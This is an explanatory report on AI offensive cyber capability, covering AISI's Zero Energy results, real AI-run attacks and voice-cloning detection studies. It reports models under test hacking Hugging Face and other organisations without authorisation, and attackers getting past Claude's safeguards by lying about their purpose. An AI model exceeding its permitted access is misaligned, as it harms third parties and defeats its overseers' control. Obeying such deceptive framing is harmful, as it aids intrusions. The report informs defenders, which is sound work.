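GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for those 11; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every run.

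The costs cover only tokens, at public prices, but they are very low for gaining control of a company's research systems. They are also falling fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months after GPT-6 Astra, did the same job in a little over a third of the time for about 40% of the money. Its median run also used fewer tokens than the 100 million AISI had allowed for The Last Ones.

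The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This took knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, where an agent could make a lot of progress by recognising a known type of weakness and applying a known technique.

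The result bears directly on OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level through zero-days, as the last section described, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify.

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI had kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them. Since even professional testers underestimated progress, outsiders should probably be cautious about predicting what AI systems won't be able to do next year.

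### How much can ten or twelve runs prove?

Ten attempts is a small number, and an agent's luck varies from run to run. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a range on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The usual 95% interval contains every value of *p*, the model's true success rate, that is reasonably consistent with the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model could be one that almost always fails or one that usually succeeds. If *p* were about 7%, the chance of three or more successes would be only 2.5%, and it would be smaller still for lower values of *p*. If *p* were about 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would also be only 2.5%, and it would be smaller for higher values.

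The calculation is simpler for 12 successes in 12 attempts, because the chance of that result is *p*<sup>12</sup>, where *p* is the true success rate. That chance is 2.5% when *p* is about 74%, so the true rate could be anything above 74%.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
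| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

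The Zero Energy results don't have this problem. The lowest plausible success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher than the highest plausible rate for a model that solved 3 in 10, and Astra's rate comes from a much harder cyber range.

The intervals account only for chance variation between runs, though. All 12 runs took place on the same network, so they don't show how much results would vary across networks. If that network had an unusual weakness, the AI could exploit it in every run, and more runs there would not reveal that the weakness was unusual.

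### How much do the caveats weaken the result?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to the models without those safeguards, not to the products on sale. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and requires extra vetting for wider access. How much this reduces the risk depends on how well the safeguards hold and how soon models without safeguards become as capable.

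The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation. Automatic endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Agents that run experiments on a company's login systems for 15 hours are likely to leave traces that a competent team could notice. In Irregular's tests, described in the last section, GPT-6 Astra was also much weaker at evading detection than at other parts of an attack. Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence about companies with good round-the-clock monitoring, but better evidence about the many without any, where a run of median length could start on Friday evening and finish on Saturday morning.

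The models also started closer to their target than AISI had intended. A router misconfiguration, which AISI had missed in its review, let them reach internal servers from their starting machine, though they still had no login. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise".

This caveat means the models did not break in from the open internet. It also weakens the claim that there was no known way through, because the NCSC had reviewed a design in which the router worked properly. Nobody yet knows whether the models would have succeeded against that design.

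But being able to reach a server doesn't give an attacker control of it, and the models still had to defeat the hardened services they found. Real intruders also often start from a foothold like this. The mistake also shows that specialists can spend five months securing a small network and still leave a hole in it. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the error helped.

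Another weakness of the test is that AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections called virtualisation-based security, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a protected area away from the rest of the operating system. This matters because the models' goal was to obtain a login secret. Runs without Credential Guard cannot show whether it would have closed some routes, made others slower or changed very little. A company that uses it has some reason to think itself better protected than Zero Energy was.

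The range's software updates also dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A company that installs every update promptly would have been at least two months more up to date. However, the models had no internet access, so they could not look up newly published flaws.

It is harder to tell whether leaving out cloud services and users made the test easier or more difficult. Most organisations now rely on outside cloud providers for logins and security tools, and AISI acknowledges that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. The test therefore omits defences that many companies depend on, but it also omits many of their weaknesses, since Zero Energy had no staff to trick and no forgotten old servers. A larger, messier network would take longer to explore but would probably have more ways in. AISI's exercise on a copy of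 its own cloud platform, described in the last section, suggests that leading models can find serious faults in cloud systems too.

Finally, the models only had to obtain one credential. They did not have to copy large amounts of data unnoticed, keep their access for weeks, or shut the company down. Administrator rights would make much of that easier, but each of those tasks gives an intruder more chances to get caught.

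Despite these caveats, the test shows that once these models have a foothold in an unwatched network with better than usual defences, they can take full control of its most sensitive part. The results do not show that the models can get past alert defenders or break in from outside. The test may also understate what the models can do, and AISI regards its results as a minimum.

### The NCSC's reading

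The NCSC published its response on the same day as AISI's results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, including decisions to accept a known risk.

The simulated network had no security team, and Haigh says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable one, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He expects attacks like these to be detectable, but says detection helps only if the defenders react in time. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which helps explain his concern about some British companies' networks.

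The NCSC helped to review the range, and part of its job is to persuade organisations to take security seriously, so it is not a detached observer. But it sees how British organisations protect their networks, which AISI's test cannot measure. Haigh gave no figure for the share of organisations that might be vulnerable, and his judgement is best read as an informed estimate.

His advice is mostly familiar. Organisations should take systems off the internet that don't need to be there, and know who is responsible for the rest. They should protect administrator accounts, use passkeys (a login method that replaces passwords) where possible, keep tested backups and rehearse what to do in an attack. They should replace or take offline any old internet-facing system that can't be updated or monitored, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside.

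Haigh's most demanding recommendation is that organisations fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days, and monitor those systems continuously. A company that installs updates once a month and has nobody on duty at weekends would have to change how it works, and probably hire people or pay an outside firm to keep watch.

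## Real attacks in which AI did much of the work

At the start of 2026, investigators of computer break-ins were fairly calm about AI. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described state-backed hackers using AI for research, phishing and coding, but none who had gained a breakthrough capability from it. In March, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. By November, Google was reporting that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human involved.

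### An exploit that AI probably wrote

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check that many services require after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google worked with the tool's maker to deal with the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it started.

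Google had to infer from the script how the criminals made it. The code was full of tutorial-style explanations, followed textbook formatting, and included a severity score that a model seemed to have made up. Google is highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

The style is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues from the type of flaw, an exception the developer had written into the program that contradicted the program's own login rules. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss this kind of mistake because they look for crashes and mishandled input, while a language model can detect that two parts of a program are inconsistent. This makes discovery by AI plausible,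 but human reviewers also find such mistakes.

The exploit also required the attacker to already have a valid username and password, so it was less powerful than the phrase "AI-built zero-day" suggests.

The same edition describes malware that uses an AI model during the attack. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which replies with where to tap or swipe. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the Play store.

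### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent, and banned the accounts involved. The company attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

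The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

Humans chose the targets. Claude then explored a target's systems, looked for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and reported back. A human decided whether to go ahead. Humans also approved the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network and made the final choice of which data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

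Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times per second, far faster than a person could type them. Its report also gives typical timings for two parts of an attack:

| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Human's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
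| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these examples, the human accounts for only about 3–5% of the time, well below the 10–20% of effort that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Neither figure is a good measure of how important the human work was. Choosing a target may take a minute, and building the framework could have taken far longer than any single attack.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers got into about one target in six. At one technology company, Claude searched internal systems, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic saw signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations.

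Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle now, because the models that solved Zero Energy a year later had to produce a real credential to pass.

The report drew sharp criticism from security specialists. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that help other defenders recognise the same attacker. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf.

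Beaumont's first complaint is hard to answer because outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure or the attribution to China without the logs. Anthropic may also have missed any part of the operation that did not involve Claude.

The techniques are less disputed. The original report said that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic wrote that the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, but stood out because it used an AI agent to orchestrate them. Beaumont's point is still useful to defenders, because existing defences should work against familiar techniques. But a small team that can attack many organisations in parallel is a new problem, even if each attack is ordinary.

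Humans and AI divided the work in a similar way a year later. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including some in government and defence, and humans still chose the targets and made the critical decisions.

### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attack that needed much less human supervision. The attacker, who was probably after money, had deployed a team of AI agents inside an organisation's cloud systems. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises Google's third-quarter threat report, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less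 than six hours.

The agents managed the scanning for vulnerable systems, fixed errors and switched between network addresses, all without manual intervention. They stole thousands of third parties' credentials. CyberInsider points out that their traffic may have been harder to tell apart from normal activity because the agents worked from a legitimate organisation's cloud.

It is less clear whether a human or the AI agents made the first break-in. Help Net Security reports that the attacker compromised the cloud systems and then deployed the agents, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents did both. If a human broke in first, the six hours don't include what is often a difficult part of an intrusion.

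Mandiant works for victims and can examine their compromised systems, so it has better evidence than Anthropic of what an attack achieved, but weaker evidence of how much of the work the model did.

The hacking techniques were not new, but Google's researchers thought the campaign was significant for its speed and independence. They also found a separate server with a system for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. Criminals can use stolen AI keys to run further attacks at someone else's expense.

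When Google published these findings in September, it said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets.

### ARTEX, a testing tool that attackers adopted

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to do much of this testing. The user connects ARTEX to a language model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and states an objective in plain language. By August, attackers were using it on systems without the owners' permission.

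The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI warned that the tool lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. It works especially well on systems that companies tend to neglect, such as supplier portals and old services.

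iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several attacks linked to the tool:

| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, also using Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A gang in South Korea | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
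| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 customer environments, through the IT company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |

The gang mostly used ARTEX, but the number of records doesn't show how much of the work the agents did or how much the gang could have stolen without them. The arrests still make this one of the better-supported cases, since the police don't sell security products. Vapor Panda's known success rate is under 5%.

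The attackers tried to sign in to 2,250 customer environments, as NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* makes clear. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the alert incorrectly says that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to that many.

More detail is available about the ConnectWise attack than about the others, and it shows that AI did some things badly. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that automated password guessing against 327 accounts failed more than 151,000 times and never succeeded. Almost 98% of the attempts hit account lockouts.

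The attackers were more successful with stolen credentials for ConnectWise's own cloud apps, which its customers' systems already trusted. With four of these credentials, they signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security company Huntress eventually found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 customer environments, and the sign-ins succeeded in more than 300 of them. In one, an app gave itself the top administrator role.

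Nobody has established how the attackers stole the app credentials. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Attackers could write scripts like that long before language models existed. AI agents sped up the campaign, but the theft of a few trusted credentials may have mattered more to its success.

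The harm is uncertain too. Microsoft, which attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, said most of the group's targeting attempts failed and that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean anyone had taken data (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). ConnectWise had to suspend several services, so its customers faced some disruption even if no data was taken. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

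Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying it was meant only for authorised testing, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November Google described a system that carries out one stage of an attack without human approval. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system connects to several language models and monitors popular web applications for security updates. When an update comes out, it compares the old and new code to work out which flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and runs it.

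Security researchers call a flaw that already has a fix an n-day, and one without a fix a zero-day. Many websites take days or weeks to install a fix, and they remain vulnerable until they do. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google thinks language models are especially effective at exploiting n-days because the models have a limited amount of material to read, such as the release notes and the code before and after the fix. A model has to search much more widely to find a zero-day.

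Google had direct evidence of the software, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. These scripts could explore a network, guess passwords, and install hidden back doors or remove those of rival hackers. Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

NDTV points out in *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* that Google did not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent was responsible for any of the data thefts, and did not name the operator or give the number of victims. The operator could have broken into some of the sites by hand. A comment in the configuration file describes the system as a "pilot", so Google may have found it at an early stage.

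Google says attackers used such systems "without a human in the loop for the first time". This claim covers finding and exploiting the flaw, but a human still had to build the system and connect it to the models. Google doesn't say who or what ran the scripts after a break-in. It seems to regard exploit_agent as a step toward worse attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which would mean between mid-February and mid-May 2027.

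In mid-2026, models under test also got into the systems of real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three other organisations.

### Are attackers exploiting more zero-days?

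If AI made zero-days much easier to find, attackers should be using more of them. Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 before August, when it counted 22.

The August figure is too high to be ordinary month-to-month variation around 11. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average rate of 11 a month, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing 22 or more in any one month:

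$$P(X \ge 22) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{21} \frac{e^{-11}\,11^k}{k!} \approx 0.2\%$$

But real zero-days are not independent. One group may use several in the same campaign, and investigators who find one often look for others nearby. Both habits make months with very high counts more common than the formula implies.

The counts also don't show who or what found the flaws. AI could raise the counts by helping attackers find more zero-days, or by helping defenders notice more of the attacks that were already happening. One month is too little to tell whether August is the start of a trend.

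Google also found that disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits of all kinds nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Some supposed exploits don't work. Hundreds of these appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Google thinks language models probably wrote them. Defenders still had to spend time checking them.

### How far to trust these reports

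Most of this evidence comes from companies with products to sell. Google's short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, describes a hacker that never sleeps, then immediately promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product meant to stop it. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign recommends that security teams experiment with AI for defence, and Anthropic sells Claude, which they could use for this.

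This is a reason to discount the slogans more than the findings. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that spies had misused its product, or that the product had invented credentials. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was also more measured than the more dramatic headlines. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes him as saying that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The FBI, which has no product to promote, also issued an alert with indicators of compromise that defenders can check against their own systems.

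The known cases are also not a fair sample, which may be a bigger problem. Google learned about exploit_agent because somebody left a server open. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no logs with any AI company. Careful attackers are therefore less likely to appear in these reports. The reports can establish that AI-driven attacks happen, but they are weak evidence of how common the attacks are or how good the best ones have become.

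Google says the attack frameworks, for now, "trade stealth for velocity". They produce a lot of unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code, which makes them easier to detect. This fits Irregular's laboratory finding that evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weak point. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve.

Even a noisy attack leaves defenders little time to react if it reaches privileged access in under three hours.

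## How a voice is copied and whether listeners notice

The second claim is that AI can pass for your son or your sister. This requires a recording of the person's voice and software that can generate words in that voice that the person never recorded.

### From a recording to new words

Microsoft's research model VALL-E, for example, handles speech much as a chatbot handles text, by predicting the next token in a sequence (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*).

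Raw audio is unwieldy because, at the quality VALL-E uses, one second consists of 24,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. So the software first compresses the recording with a program called a codec. The codec divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. A three-second recording becomes 225 slices, or 1,800 codes. The first codes in each slice carry broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail.

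To make the voice say something new, the user types a sentence. The software turns it into phonemes, the basic sounds of the language, and gives them to the model along with the codes from the recording. The model then predicts the first code of each new slice:

$$P(\text{new speech}) = \prod_t P(c_t \mid c_{<t},\ \text{recording},\ \text{text})$$

Here $c_t$ is the code for slice *t*, and $c_{<t}$ stands for the codes already generated. Each new code depends on the speech so far, the sample of the person's voice and the words to be spoken. A second model fills in the other seven codes, and the codec turns them all back into sound.

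VALL-E does not need retraining for each new person. It learned how voices continue over time by training on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. When Wang and colleagues withheld the sample of the speaker's voice from the system's first stage, the words were just as accurate, but similarity to the speaker, as scored by software, fell from 0.585 to 0.236. Real recordings of the same person scored 0.754.

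Many systems also use a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that describes the voice as a whole. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a model that receives both the encoded recording and the embedding.

VALL-E reproduced the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room as well as the voice. This may be a drawback for scammers, since a voice copied from a cheerful holiday video may sound too cheerful for a frightened phone call.

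### Typed speech and live conversion

VALL-E is a text-to-speech system, so a person or a language model has to supply the words. The speech software itself adds little delay. *Alania-2* (2026) reports that a Turkish text-to-speech system produces its first sound in about a tenth of a second.

The alternative is voice conversion, in which software changes a human caller's own voice. The caller can laugh, interrupt and answer questions without typing.

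Most of the listening tests described here used text-to-speech clips that researchers had prepared in advance, so the tests show how good a clone can sound but not how convincing it would be in a live conversation.

### Where "three seconds of audio" comes from

The claim that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice comes mainly from VALL-E. Earlier systems could also do it with three seconds, but only for voices similar to those in their training data.

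Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on 40 speakers it had never encountered, using a three-second sample of each. Native English speakers rated how much the result sounded like the person, from 1 to 5. The clones averaged 4.38 and real recordings 4.5. On a second set of speakers, with more varied accents, the clones averaged 3.81 and real recordings 4.29. Only six people rated similarity, so these figures are rough.

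Three seconds of audio was therefore enough to copy some voices well, though a longer sample worked better. On the second set, the software score rose from 0.38 with three seconds to 0.48 with ten.

Current systems still benefit from more audio. *Alania-2* accepts samples of 3 to 30 seconds but recommends 20 to 30. In a test with four speakers, the likeness score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio to 0.64–0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Longer samples made the speech break down. With moderate background noise in the sample, the system skipped 29–49% of the words it was supposed to say.

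So three seconds of audio is closer to a minimum than a recommended amount. This is only mildly reassuring, because many people have posted a video with 20 seconds of clear speech.

### Does the clone sound human?

Press reports often merge two questions: whether a clone sounds human, and whether it sounds like the person it copies.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only each speaker's first two recorded responses. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

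Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for read sentences and 77% for spontaneous answers. The spontaneous clips tended to be longer, so the experiment couldn't establish whether length or spontaneity made the difference.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found clones even harder to spot. The researchers also used ElevenLabs but gave it about four minutes of each speaker's voice. Fifty listeners in the UK judged 40 clones and 40 real voices, and called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. In a second experiment, 50 new listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human.

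The larger sample of each voice and the editing may both have helped. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, and regenerated any clones that had obvious faults. A scammer can also redo a faulty clip before leaving a voicemail, but not during a live conversation.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger test, run as an online game. In it, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings.

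These studies report their results in different ways, so it helps to convert them to one measure, the share of clips that listeners took for human:

| Study | Fake voices | Real voices |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first clone experiment | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second clone experiment | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 29% | 64% |

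The two figures in each row would be equal if listeners couldn't tell real voices from fakes at all. They are nearly equal in the study by Lavan and colleagues. The gap is widest in Müller and Choong's study, but their test included many older designs that are easier to spot. In that test, players mistook 39% of the fakes from commercial services for real voices, the same share that Barrington and colleagues found. Overall, the results suggest that people have a limited ability to detect good clones, and that careful editing can remove most of it.

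All these listeners were on the lookout for fakes, so people answering an ordinary call would probably do worse.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners using scripts from scam calls. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the study used two AI voices and two human ones, so one odd voice could have shifted the result a lot. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones of anyone.

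### Real voices that people take for fakes

Müller and Choong were most struck by the errors on real speech. In a 2021 version of the game, players correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real recordings. Five years later, accuracy on fakes was almost the same, but accuracy on real recordings was 8.6 percentage points lower. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recorded speech in general.

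Good voice clones seem to make people doubt real voices. In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners heard real voices mixed with generic AI voices, which are fairly easy to spot, and called 81% of the real voices human. A different group heard the same real recordings mixed with clones and called only 62% of the real voices human.

The comparison with 2021 is imperfect, though. Some of the real speech in the newer game came from collections published after 2021, so those clips may have been harder to recognise as real. The players also chose to take part, and the two groups may have differed.

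Suspicion has a cost in a family emergency, because the frightened person on the line may really be your daughter.

### Are older people easier to fool?

The grandparent scam targets older people, but the studies provide little evidence about them, and no good evidence about an 80-year-old with hearing loss. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites the earlier game, in which older players were more susceptible. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age in 2026, but their analysis by age covered only people between 18 and 49. Barrington and colleagues also found no effect of age, but their listeners' average age was 35.

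### Does it sound like that person?

In their identity experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, which the paper rounds to about 80%. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two real speakers with similar voices.

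Tang and Groh (*VIPBench*, 2026) asked the same question about 100 American public figures. Their 1,290 listeners compared real recordings with clones made by Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. When the pair was a voice and its clone, they answered "same person" 59% of the time on average. That figure comes from 4,024 of the study's 124,876 judgments, and most of the rest concerned voices blended from two speakers.

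| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips, same speaker | 100% | 69% |
| Real clip and clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Two real clips, different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Listeners accepted clones much less often in the second study (59% of the time), but they also accepted two genuine recordings of one person only 69% of the time. They therefore accepted clones about 86% as often as genuine pairs (59 ÷ 69), compared with 83% in the study by Barrington and colleagues. By this rough measure, the two sets of clones did about equally well.

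Most of the difference probably comes from the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered prompts through one web application, so two clips of the same person had much in common. Three quarters of the pairs also consisted of single sentences read aloud. Tang and Groh took their real clips from different interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, mood and style of speaking can all change.

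A person's voice varies more than people tend to assume. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that people produce their voices anew each time, in different circumstances, so a voice is not a fixed imprint like a fingerprint. When Tang and Groh used two segments of a single recording, the share of "same person" answers rose to 91%.

Tang and Groh also made different speakers harder to tell apart by matching them on accent group, gender and age, which helps explain why listeners judged 26% of those pairs to be the same person. The two studies had no cloning service in common, so some of the gap could also come from the software.

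Clones vary a lot in how convincing they are, which averages don't show. In Tang and Groh's study, most listeners judged the two voices to be different people in 26% of the clone pairs, and listeners split evenly on another 16%. A scammer who can make several versions and pick the best will do better than the average.

Familiarity with the speaker should also matter. After each pair, Tang and Groh asked listeners to name the first speaker from four options or say they didn't know. In 78% of judgments, listeners did not pick the right name. The paper does not give the 59% figure separately for listeners who recognised the speaker, so we can't tell from it whether familiarity protects against clones. Earlier research suggests that people who know a voice are better at recognising that two genuine recordings are of the same person, but rejecting a good copy is a different skill. Even a fan knows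 a celebrity's voice less well than a mother knows her son's, so tests with relatives and friends are more informative.

Voice-recognition software can be easier to fool than people. The four most accurate systems that Tang and Groh tested usually matched a clone to the person it copied, with error rates of 3.0–4.6%, even though human listeners often thought the clone was someone else. A bank that uses such software to identify customers might therefore accept a clone that wouldn't convince the customer's family.

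### Accents are harder to copy

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that VALL-E's training data did not cover accented speakers well. Newer systems seem to have a similar weakness, at least in Mandarin. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with a standard accent and 20 with a heavy regional one, from about 20 seconds of audio per speaker.

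The 67 listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals. They also found clones easier to understand than the real recordings, especially for accented speakers. This is probably because the systems had shifted the accent towards the standard one, making the speech clearer but less like the person's own.

The difference in likeness was reliable for two of the three systems but not for ElevenLabs, though listeners rated its clones as less similar to the originals overall. The usual software measures of likeness did not detect the problem once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's real voice varied, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a clone has kept the accent.

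A relative's strong accent may therefore give some protection, especially if the family shares it. The study can't confirm this because it excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers.

Accents can also mislead listeners. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners, all living in the UK, judged British-accented voices to be more human than American-accented ones, whether or not the voices were real.

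### Can people learn to hear the difference?

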